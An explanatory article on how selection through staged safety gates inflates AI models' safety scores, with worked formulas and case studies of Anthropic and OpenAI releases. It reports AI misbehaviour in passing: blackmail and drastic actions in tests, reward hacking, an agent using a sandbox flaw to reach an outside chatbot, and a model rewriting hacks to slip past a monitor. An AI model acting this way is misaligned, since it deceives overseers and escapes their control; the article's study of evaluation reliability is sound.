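# Selection effects that make AI models passing staged safety gates look safer than they are

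## What a safety gate measures and why a pass flatters the model

A safety gate is a test with a pass mark that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must meet before its developer moves it to the next stage of release. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these tests before letting their own staff use a new model and again before releasing it to the public. Some models fail and go back for more work, developers drop others, and the rest advance. The published safety scores therefore belong to models that passed partly because of those scores. Every score also depends somewhat on luck, so models that pass tend to look safer on the test than they are. Statisticians have long known of the same pattern in auctions, investment decisions and drug trials.

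### How a staged release works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the model runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, when staff use it; and external deployment, when customers do. Anthropic works in a similar order. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes company engineers using the new models on software projects during prerelease testing.

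A candidate is whatever a developer submits to a gate. It may be a finished model or a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training. A developer can have many checkpoints of one model and need only one of them.

Developers do sometimes send candidate models back for more work. OpenAI's account of safety work on long-running models describes pausing the internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen and worked on the model's behaviour and monitoring. Better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in production, which is some evidence that tests of this kind measure real differences in safety.

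People make the final decision, and they seldom base it on a single number. In updating its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, OpenAI explained that an internal safety group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's judgements on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold come down to "vibes". He asks what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold, though he agrees that the model had not crossed it.

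So a fixed pass mark is a simplification, but it does little harm here. If a committee is more likely to approve a release when the failure count is low, then luck in the count helps choose the model, just as it would under a written rule. The size of the effect is harder to work out without a written rule.

### The true failure rate and the measured one

A gate's score comes from a battery, a fixed set of prompts or scenarios. The developer runs the candidate model on all of them, and a person or another AI model grades each response as safe or unsafe. The measured failure rate is the share of unsafe responses. Developers often publish the share of safe responses instead. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, gives a harmless response rate for single-message requests.

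The true failure rate is the share of unsafe responses the model would give over unlimited prompts of the same kind. This is the number that matters, but nobody can observe it directly. The measured rate is an estimate of it that includes noise, the chance error that pushes the estimate up or down.

Some of the noise comes from the choice of prompts. A battery holds a few hundred or a few thousand of the many possible prompts, and a different selection would have included a few more or fewer that draw unsafe answers from the model. The model adds noise too, because it normally picks each word of its answer by weighted chance, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Graders also pass some unsafe answers and fail some safe ones.

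This kind of noise is fairly large. Suppose a model with a true failure rate of 5% is tested on 200 prompts. On average, it will give 10 unsafe answers. In about three runs out of four, the count will be from 7 to 13, giving a measured rate of 3.5% to 6.5%, and in the remaining runs it will fall outside that range.

Developers know this and partly allow for it. The Opus 5.5 system card notes that the model's election integrity results were slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error, so noise alone could explain the gap. A margin of error describes how far chance may have moved a score in either direction, but it doesn't account for chance having mostly moved passing scores in the model's favor.

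Two other kinds of error are systematic, so repeating the test will not reveal them. A grader may consistently overlook one type of harm, which makes every candidate look safer by a similar amount. The battery may also resemble real use poorly, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses these last two problems as limits of fixed test sets, which OpenAI uses alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing (a deliberate search for bad behaviour). A model can have a low true failure rate on the kind of prompts tested and still do badly in real use. Selection is a separate problem, and would make passing models look safer than they are even if the battery matched real use perfectly.

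### One hundred equally safe models

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models and, unknown to anyone, each has a true failure rate of 5%. Each model takes a 200-prompt test and passes if its measured failure rate is 4% or less, which allows at most 8 unsafe answers.

None of the candidates should pass, but about 33 will because they happened to get a low count. Their average measured rate will be about 3.3%. If the developer then retests all the candidates on fresh prompts, the average for those 33 goes back to 5%, and only about 11 of them pass again.

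| Group | Candidates | Average measured rate, first test | Average measured rate, second test | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Passed the first test | 33 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Failed the first test | 67 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The gap between 3.3% and 5% is the inflation, or how much safer the candidates that passed look on the selecting test than they truly are on that kind of test. The models did not change between the two tests. A developer who did not know about selection might well look for another cause, such as a harder second set of prompts or a late change that damaged the model.

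The failed group's average can also mislead, because it improves from 5.8% to 5% without any change to the models. If the developer had retrained those 67 models between tests, the retraining would have appeared to work.

The more selective the gate, the more the scores of passing models understate their true failure rates. With a pass mark of 10%, nearly all of the 100 candidates would pass, and their average score would stay at 5%. If the developer instead released only the candidate with the lowest score, that score would typically be around 1.5%, or three unsafe answers in 200, even though the model truly fails 5% of the time.

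Selection can inflate published safety scores even when a developer has only one candidate model. Suppose the developer runs one test and releases the model only if it passes. Noise that worsens the score makes the model less likely to pass, and if it fails, the public sees no score. Published scores therefore come disproportionately from tests where noise helped the model, so over many such releases they will be too good on average. For any single release, nobody can tell from the score alone how lucky the model was, and a few models will have passed despite bad luck.

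### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Two old ideas describe what happens in the table. Regression to the mean is the tendency of things that someone picked for extreme measurements to measure less extreme when tested again. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, using the heights of parents and their children. The winner's curse is the same fact from the chooser's side: the score of whatever someone chose because its score was good is biased upwards. ("Upwards" here means towards looking better. For a failure rate, that is a number that is too low.)

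The second name comes from auctions. Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, traces it to Capen and colleagues' 1971 study of sealed bids. When several companies each estimate an item's value and bid accordingly, the winner is likely to have overestimated it.

In 1984 the organisation researchers Harrison and March studied the matter for decisions in general. They called the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision-maker expected from it "postdecision surprise". *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that selection alone makes this surprise a disappointment on average. Someone who estimates the value of several options without bias, and then takes the option with the highest estimate, should expect to get less than that estimate.

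The winner's estimate is more inflated when there are more options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum essay on the 2006 paper, repeats a textbook example in which all options have the same true value. The winner's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error (the usual measure of how widely such errors scatter) with 3 options, and by about 2 with 30.

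The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, though it shrinks more slowly than people first thought. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that paper replaced a set of simulation results that were too low. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart (the original paper gave 0.22), and 0.07 when they are three apart. Checkpoints of one model saved a short while apart in training probably differ little in safety, so the disappointment from choosing among them would be near the high end of that range.

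A gate with a pass mark accepts any candidate that is good enough, not just the best one. Economists call this kind of choice "satisficing", and Marks (2013) analyzes it in *The Satisficer's Curse*. Marks finds a systematic overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold, and regards this as the most general of the three curses. It requires only a threshold, whereas the auction version requires rival bidders and the version in Smith and Winkler requires a highest-valued option.

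### The parallel with drug trials

Medicine has used a staged system of this kind for decades. In phase I, a company gives a new drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. Phase II is an exploratory trial, often in one or a few hundred patients, to look for signs that the drug works and help settle the dose. If the results look promising, the company runs a larger phase III trial, which normally assigns hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. Regulators rely mainly on phase III when they decide on approval. A promising phase II result is much like a passed gate, since the company carries the drug forward partly because a noisy measurement came out well. Phase III then measures the same drug again in new patients, and because companies and researchers have published many pairs of phase II and phase III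 results, anyone can check how far the first result tends to shrink. No comparable public record exists for AI models, so drug trials are the closest well-documented parallel. The parallel is inexact because a developer may retrain a model between gates or reuse prompts from an earlier gate in a later one, whereas phase III tests the same molecule in new patients.

### Why a useful gate can still overstate safety

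The error in the winner's curse is taking the estimate for the chosen option at face value. The selection itself is usually not a mistake. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says explicitly that the decision-maker is not choosing badly.

A gate can select safer models and still make them look safer than they are. Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates in the example have a true failure rate of 3% and the other 50 a rate of 7%, with the same test and pass mark. About 43 of the safer models pass, along with about 3 of the less safe ones. The average true failure rate is 5% among all the candidates and about 3.2% among those that pass, but the average measured rate among those that pass is 2.7%. A developer would be right to report that the gate had selected safer models, but wrong to report 2.7% as their failure rate. The error is smaller than in the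 case where all the models were equally safe.

People also often confuse an unbiased test with an unbiased score. A test is unbiased if its errors average to zero over many runs, and a developer may have good evidence that a battery meets this standard. The scores of the models that pass can still be biased, because selection discards some of the runs. In the first example, the average over all 100 candidates was 5%, which was exactly right, but the average over the 33 that passed was 3.3%.

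Simpson illustrates the distinction with simulated trials of teaching methods. Among trials of methods whose true effect was 0.6 (on a standard scale for comparing such effects), the measured effects averaged 0.6, as expected of unbiased trials. Among trials that measured 0.6, the true effects averaged only 0.48, and in about 1.5% of them the method did harm. The second case always applies to a policy-maker reading a trial result, who knows the measured effect and wants to know the true one. It also applies to someone reading a model's passing score.

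In *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, a comment on Simpson's article, Gelman (2023) writes that a randomised trial leads to unbiased estimates "but only if all results are reported". He adds that the curse hurts careful researchers most, because their honest estimates have to compete with inflated ones. AI developers could face the same pressure. A company that corrected its passing score for selection would publish a higher failure rate than a rival that had an equally safe model but made no correction.

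## Listing every point at which the model was selected

A reader cannot tell from a passing score how much luck contributed to it, so the reader also needs the model's selection history, a record of every time a test result affected which version of the model went forward.

Asking whether a worse test result would have changed what the developer did next identifies most of the points at which the model was selected. A test helped select the model if a worse result would have led the developer to drop the candidate, retrain it, rerun the test or delay the release. If the developer would have carried on regardless, luck in the result did not affect the choice, and the score needs no correction for selection.

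### Reconstructing a history

As an invented example, suppose a developer publishes four safety scores for a new model. An outsider who obtained the company's test log might find the following.

| Step | What the developer did | Test runs | Would a worse score have changed the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran a refusal battery on ten checkpoints and kept the two with the lowest failure rates | 10 | Yes |
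| 2 | Ran a privacy battery on those two and kept the one that passed | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Ran a coding battery on the remaining checkpoint, which failed; retrained it and ran the battery again, and it passed | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Approved the release, then ran a fourth battery, having promised to publish the result whatever it was | 1 | No |

The developer ran 15 tests and published four scores, which deserve different amounts of trust. The refusal score is one of the two best out of ten, so luck probably inflated it the most. The privacy score is the better of only two. Both come from the checkpoint before the retraining in step 3, so they may no longer describe the released model. The coding score comes from the retrained version, but on a second attempt. Nobody used the fourth score to choose anything. A selection history therefore has to cover each score separately, because a single history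 for the whole model would hide these differences.

Some reruns are easy to overlook. For example, after a candidate fails, an engineer may find that the grader marked several harmless answers as unsafe. Correcting the mistake is right, but if engineers look for mistakes only after bad results, they will leave in place the ones that helped a model pass. The same thing happens when staff remove "unfair" prompts after seeing which ones the candidate failed. In such cases, the log may show only one run, although the developer in effect gave the candidate a second chance.

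Who saw the scores also matters. A result that only a release committee sees can affect whether a model goes forward, but not how the model behaves. If the training team sees it too, the team may adjust the model until it does well on that test. This is a separate problem from luck, and detecting it requires different evidence.

### Claude Opus 4 and the "lucky roll"

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its Claude 4 models, including Claude Opus 4. It contained an alignment assessment, which is a check for signs that a model deceives people, hides goals or otherwise acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic tested many checkpoints during training, and the results informed further training.

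The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that this method would prevent a misaligned model from being released. The card did not state a rule for when to stop, but nostalgebraist inferred that the developer would keep training and testing the model until it passed enough of the tests, then release it. Every model released under such a rule passes most of its tests, because the developer would otherwise have kept working, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

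Nostalgebraist described two kinds of unsafe model that could pass the tests: one that recognises them and behaves well in order to be released, and one that behaves well only in the particular cases tested. A footnote added a form of the winner's curse that requires neither deception nor memorisation. The released checkpoint might simply be the first "lucky roll" to pass, and still share the other checkpoints' tendency to fail similar tests that weren't used in the selection.

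Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but criticized the system card for offering very little evidence that it wasn't. A company that had mistakenly cleared a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

Two people who co-wrote the assessment replied. One said that the inferred rule described this release poorly, because the assessment relied mostly on adaptive techniques, meaning searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and less on fixed sets of prompts. For example, automated searches and staff experiments had revealed that the model sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative, and Anthropic never built a fixed test for this. The same co-author said that the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment. When the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, the team made only some general efforts to improve its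 character, because it did not understand the cause and considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix.

In the other co-author's version of the stopping rule, the team continues until it is reasonably confident that no remaining problem is serious enough to justify delaying the launch. If one test had supplied a lot of information for training, the team gave more weight to another. Because staff had examined early snapshots as well as the final model, they thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point.

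The second co-author conceded that training and testing were not completely separate and that the team had not set any test aside until the end, but believed it had done enough to avoid a serious problem. The first conceded that "many of the same dynamics ultimately apply" to adaptive searching, though they set in later than with a fixed battery of tests. A developer can still keep changing a model until the developer's best search methods no longer find bad behaviour.

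The co-authors also said they had never offered the assessment as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The first of them thought the argument for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause catastrophe, and was "genuinely unsure" whether the assessment had missed important misbehaviour.

These replies answer part of the criticism. A new search on each snapshot gives a model less opportunity to learn particular prompts, and fewer attempts to fix a problem mean fewer chances of a lucky pass. But the second co-author's rule is still a stopping rule. If the team would have delayed the launch after a worse result, then the actual result helped select the model.

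The first co-author also accepted that nostalgebraist's description was accurate for some "mundane" behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. Those are the behaviours that developers most often measure with fixed sets of tests and publish as percentages, so the criticism applies best to the scores that look most exact.

Evidence from early snapshots helps readers detect luck as well as deception. If the snapshots just before and after the chosen one failed often, its pass was probably lucky, whereas luck is less likely if they all did well. Readers can't make this comparison if the model card gives only the final score.

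Written logs are useful because even someone who worked on the assessment could misremember part of the history shortly after the release. In the exchange, the first co-author initially said that Anthropic had made no attempt to reduce the model's drastic actions, then withdrew the statement and said there had been some mitigation, though it probably had little effect.

Nostalgebraist proposed using some tests much less often, ideally only once, after all other work on the model had ended. But, as nostalgebraist also pointed out, it is hard to know what to do if the model fails. The developer will presumably try to fix it, and will from then on be using the test to guide the work.

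### What changed with Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had a more formal way of keeping its tests apart from training. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared it to the usual machine learning practice of splitting data into a training set, a validation set for comparing attempted improvements, and a test set that developers don't use until the end.

The process starts with what Anthropic calls an outer layer of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, audits of the model and monitoring of its use. When this layer reveals a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use the test to see which fixes work. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, unlike either the original problem or the test. Staff do not train the model against the outer layer or use it to compare fixes.

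For subtler problems, Anthropic also tries to understand the cause before acting. Its work on blackmail took several months and used training data very different from the test scenarios. Anthropic left some other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it had not studied them enough to make a principled fix.

Keeping audits out of training makes it harder for a model to learn the tests, but it does not remove selection. Suppose an audit finds a serious fault, Anthropic changes the model, and a second audit finds nothing. Nobody trained the model on the audits, but the first result led to a new version and the second allowed that version to go forward. The second result could be partly due to luck. A held-out confirmation test must also have had no influence on any earlier decision to change the model or let it go forward.

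Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use it, but later acknowledged in the system card that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it first made that decision. While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen some reward hacking, where a model finds a trick that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. The most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, and Anthropic's evaluations had not caught it.

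The company responded with new training exercises that penalised the model for gaining access it should not have, using destructive workarounds and going beyond its task. It designed these exercises to be unlike its evaluations and did not check them against any evaluation while building them. Later versions therefore differed from the one that first passed into staff use, which is why a history should give the exact version behind each score. The episode does not show that the first pass was lucky, because the tests may just have been too unlike the work.

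Anthropic judged there was a low risk that training had fitted the model to its alignment tests, but it reported that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This might have taught the model to reason less openly, which would weaken any test that relies on reading its reasoning. Anthropic did not know how large the effect was.

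In an experiment in the same document, Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt at each record, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second setup unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against the monitor. Both the feedback and the extra attempts contributed to the improvement. Even so, someone who knew only that a record had got past the monitor would judge it very differently after learning it was the fiftieth version.

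### The reviews between OpenAI's stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, research, staff use and public release, with at least two gates between them. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes the company's November 2026 account in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

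Before staff can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of staff work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. These records are closer to real work than invented prompts. But if OpenAI replays the same records for every candidate, they form a fixed battery, and selection can inflate the results as it can with any other fixed battery.

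More tests follow before public release. An automated system attacks the model to check its robustness, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model. If a bad set of alerts could delay the release, the period of staff use is also a test, and its results need the same caution as a battery score.

There may also be gates before the first review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as something the company was still working towards. Under such a rule, developers could use test results to choose which training runs to continue, long before anyone proposed a finished model for release.

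The history should also record failures that led to no change in the model. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in its sandbox to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking, which repaired the sandbox. A better result on a later containment test would be evidence about the new barriers, not evidence that the model had become less inclined to escape.

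Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership makes decisions on the safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An outsider would also want to know whether the people training the model saw the test results before the review.

### What developers disclose

The results in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 come from the final snapshot with safeguards in place, unless otherwise noted. Anthropic says it generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training, and bases its judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend gives some protection against luck, because a final score far out of line with earlier ones should prompt questions. Anthropic's description omits how many snapshots it tested and how often it ran each test.

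Other results combine several versions of a model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. This is a reasonable way to look for a behaviour across a training run, but a rate from the combined sample could be higher or lower than the released model's rate.

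Outside testers may also see a version that is not the final one. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day of the model's release, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned an earlier snapshot, which METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The tests measured how well the model could do AI research, not how safe it was. If they had measured safety, readers would still need to know what Anthropic changed in the nearly seven weeks before release.

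A developer can disclose that its audit scores may be off without giving readers enough information to correct them. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

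Developers differ in how much they publish. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. That is one commentator's opinion of an older model, and a card's length is a poor guide to whether it includes a full list of test runs.

Unreleased models are even harder to count. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two internal models that Anthropic covered in August 2026, one of which it did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. An unreleased model belongs in another model's selection history only if the developer compared their results when deciding which to release. Formal rules may not require a record of that comparison. For instance, the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally released models, but internal ones only in some cases.

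Outsiders are getting better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that include discussions with employees. They could ask to see the test logs. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour beyond its system cards, and promises clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it sets those criteria before seeing the results, it will have less room to publish only the good ones.

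### Facts to ask for

Published documents usually leave out several of the facts below, so an outside reader may have to ask the developer for them.

- **Candidates:** how many checkpoints and models the developer considered, including those it dropped, and how far apart in training the checkpoints were.
- **Version:** which snapshot produced each published score, with which safeguards, and what the developer changed afterwards.
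- **Pass mark:** what result would have stopped the model from going forward, and whether the developer decided this before seeing any scores.
- **Runs:** how many times each candidate took each test, and how the developer chose which run to publish.
- **Other scores:** the results of the candidates that failed, and of the snapshots closest to the one released.
- **Changes to the test:** any prompts, graders or scoring rules that staff altered after seeing results, and whether they checked good results as carefully as bad ones.
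- **Response to failure:** whether the developer dropped the candidate, retrained it, repaired its surroundings or accepted the problem.
- **Access:** who saw the prompts and scores, and whether they could still change the model.
- **Unused tests:** which tests, if any, had influenced no decision before the final run, and what the developer had committed to do if the model failed them.

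## Calculating the inflation from one gate, several gates and repeated attempts

A reader with the full selection history can estimate how much of a passing score is luck. The calculation requires the size of the battery, the pass mark and the first score of every candidate, including those that failed. The main version assumes that true failure rates and noise both follow normal distributions. This assumption works well when each candidate gives a few dozen unsafe answers and badly when most give one or none, so rare failures require a different calculation.

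### The formulas for one gate

A candidate's measured failure rate is its true failure rate plus noise. Rates below are percentages, and differences between rates are in percentage points.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Average true failure rate of all the candidates that take the test |
| t | Standard deviation of the true failure rates, or how much the candidates really differ |
| s | Standard deviation of the noise, or how far one candidate's score would scatter over many tests on fresh prompts |
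| S | Standard deviation of the measured rates, √(t² + s²) |
| c | Pass mark; a candidate passes if its measured rate is c or lower |
| a | (m − c)/S, the distance from the average down to the pass mark in units of S |
| φ(a) | Height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at a |
| Φ(a) | Area under that curve to the left of a, so that 1 − Φ(a) is the share of candidates that pass |
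| h(a) | φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), the average passer's lead over the average candidate in units of S |

The noise is independent of the true rate, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, which gives S. To find the passers' average score, take the standard bell curve and average the part beyond a. The slope of the curve at any point z is −z·φ(z), so adding up z·φ(z) from a outwards gives φ(a). Dividing by the area of that part, 1 − Φ(a), gives h(a). Passers therefore score h(a) standard deviations better than the average candidate:

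**average measured rate of passers = m − S·h(a)**

Only part of this lead is real. When two independent bell-curve quantities add up to an unusual total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. Real differences account for t²/S² of the variance in scores, which is the test's reliability, and noise accounts for the other s²/S². Multiplying the lead by each share gives the other two formulas:

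**average true rate of passers = m − (t²/S)·h(a)**

**inflation = (s²/S)·h(a)**

The effect doesn't depend on true rates following a bell curve. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as an integral that allows any distribution of true drug effects. That integral has no simpler general form, but if we assume a bell curve, we can calculate the effect on a pocket calculator.

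*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each answer as a trial that comes out safe or unsafe. With this approach, the noise is s = √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent prompts and a true rate of p, written as a fraction. Then t = √(v − s²), where v is the variance of all the candidates' first scores.

The subtraction fails for a reader who has only the passers' scores, because excluding everything below the pass mark reduces the spread. In the example that follows, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 points across all candidates but only 0.63 among the passers, which is less than that of the noise alone.

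### A running example

Suppose the true failure rates of a developer's candidates average 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so m = 5% and t = 1. The battery has about 475 prompts, so s is also one point. S is then √2, or 1.414 points, and the reliability is 0.5. The developer sets the pass mark at 3.59%, one S below the average, so a = 1 and h(a) = 1.525.

About 16% of the candidates pass. Their measured failure rates average 5 − 1.414 × 1.525 = 2.84%, and their true rates average 5 − 0.707 × 1.525 = 3.92%. The inflation is the difference, 1.08 percentage points. The models that pass are safer on average than the full set of candidates, but their average true failure rate is still above the pass mark.

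A stricter pass mark gives safer passers and more inflated scores:

| Pass mark | a | Share that pass | Measured rate of passers | True rate of passers | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.83% | −2 | 98% | 4.92% | 4.96% | 0.04 |
| 6.41% | −1 | 84% | 4.59% | 4.80% | 0.20 |
| 5.00% | 0 | 50% | 3.87% | 4.44% | 0.56 |
| 3.59% | 1 | 16% | 2.84% | 3.92% | 1.08 |
| 2.17% | 2 | 2% | 1.64% | 3.32% | 1.68 |

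Moving the pass mark from 3.59% to 2.17% improves the passers' measured rate by 1.2 points and their true rate by only 0.6.

Quadrupling the battery to 1,900 prompts halves the noise to 0.5 points. If the pass mark stays at 3.59%, inflation falls from 1.08 to about 0.39 points, and only 10% of candidates now pass. Those that pass are also safer, with an average true rate of 3.44%, because fewer weak candidates get through by luck.

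The calculation for 475 prompts assumed that the prompts were independent, but test writers often produce many versions of one template, and a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (prompts per family − 1) × (correlation within a family). If the 475 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 250 independent prompts. The noise rises to 1.38 points and the inflation to about 1.55, although the reported size of the battery is unchanged.

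### The inflation for one particular model

The 1.08-point figure is an average over all the models that pass. For a single model with a known true rate, t is zero and S equals s. If that rate is 5%, a is 1.41 and the model passes on 7.9% of its attempts. When it passes, its score is too good by an average of 1.87 points.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average inflation when it passes |
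|---|---|---|
| 3% | 72% | 0.47 |
| 4% | 34% | 1.08 |
| 5% | 7.9% | 1.87 |
| 6% | 0.8% | 2.74 |

The least safe models have the most inflated passing scores, because they need the most luck to pass. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in online experiments, where companies test product changes and keep those that seem to work. The bias increases with the noise and the threshold, and decreases with the true effect.

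When a model is truly worse than the pass mark, the inflation is at least the gap between the two. A larger battery therefore helps mainly by making such a model less likely to pass. Enlarging the battery to 1,900 prompts cuts the 5% model's chance of passing from 7.9% to 0.2%, but reduces its inflation only from 1.87 to 1.56 points.

These figures are slightly off because unsafe answers come in whole numbers. With 475 prompts, a model passes if it gives at most 17 unsafe answers. An exact calculation gives the 5% model about a 9% chance of passing, with an inflation of about 1.7 points. The bell curve is close enough here, but it becomes less accurate as the counts fall.

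### Choosing the best of several candidates

Some developers set no pass mark at an early stage and keep the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one. In the symbols used here, the inflation is (s²/S)·κ, which is the one-gate formula with a different multiplier. With K candidates, κ is the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen.

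In the running example, keeping the best of ten candidates inflates the score by 1.09 points, almost the same amount as a pass mark that lets 16% through. A reader who knows only that a developer "picked the best of about ten checkpoints" can still roughly estimate the inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, such formulas were roughly right on average but several points off in some settings.

If the candidates are equally safe, S equals s and the inflation is s·κ. Since s falls with the square root of the number of prompts, halving the inflation takes four times as many prompts. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for public rankings of language models. Keeping the inflation below 0.25 percentage points when choosing among ten equally safe checkpoints with a 5% failure rate would take about 18,000 prompts, if the checkpoints' errors were independent.

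Candidate checkpoints usually don't have independent errors, because they all take the same test, and a test that happens to be easy makes every candidate look safer. Hu and Tang split the noise into a part that all the candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part cannot affect which candidate scores best, so it adds nothing to the winner's inflation on average, and only the specific part belongs in the formula. With a fixed pass mark, both parts count towards s, because an easy test lets more candidates through.

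### A second gate

The candidates that survive the first gate are safer and more alike. Animal breeders call this loss of variation the Bulmer effect. Choosing the best parents in each generation leaves smaller differences to select on. According to *Response to genomic selection*, selecting on a normally distributed score cuts its variance by the fraction k = h(a)·(h(a) − a), which is 0.80 in the running example. The variance of the true rates falls by less because the score only partly reflects them. It falls by 0.80 times the reliability of 0.5, or 40%, from 1.0 to 0.60.

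A second battery of the same size adds the same noise as the first, but the real variation among the survivors is smaller. Its reliability among them is therefore 0.60/(0.60 + 1), or about 0.375, compared with 0.50 at the first gate. Luck accounts for more of the differences between scores.

If the second battery uses fresh prompts, the survivors average 3.92% on it, which is their average true rate. This second score is unbiased as long as nobody selects on it. If the developer then applies the same pass mark of 3.59%, about 39% of the survivors pass again. These models have an average true rate of 3.46% but average 2.69% on the second battery, so the inflation is 0.77 points. Their first scores also average 2.69%, because the developer selected on both scores, so averaging the two would not remove the error.

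The second inflation is smaller only because the second gate is less selective, passing 39% of its candidates while the first passed 16%. If the developer tightened the pass mark until the second gate also passed 16%, the inflation would be about 1.2 points, more than at the first gate. The second gate also improves safety less than the first. With the same pass mark as the first gate, it lowers the average true rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 1.08.

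*Note on Repeated Selection in the Normal Case* (Robson, 1964) works out the general case for plant breeders, who screen a population year after year. Each year's measurement is the plant's true quality plus a new, independent error. After the first selection, the survivors' true qualities are no longer normally distributed, so reapplying the one-gate formulas is only an approximation. Robson's solution treats the true quality and all the yearly measurements as jointly normal and takes the part of that distribution where every measurement clears its threshold. For the two gates here, that method and the approximation both give a true rate of 3.46%.

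### When gates share their noise

AI developers can violate Robson's assumption of a new error each time by reusing the same battery. If the prompts, answers and grades all repeat exactly, every model that passed the first gate passes the second with the same score, so the second pass adds no evidence.

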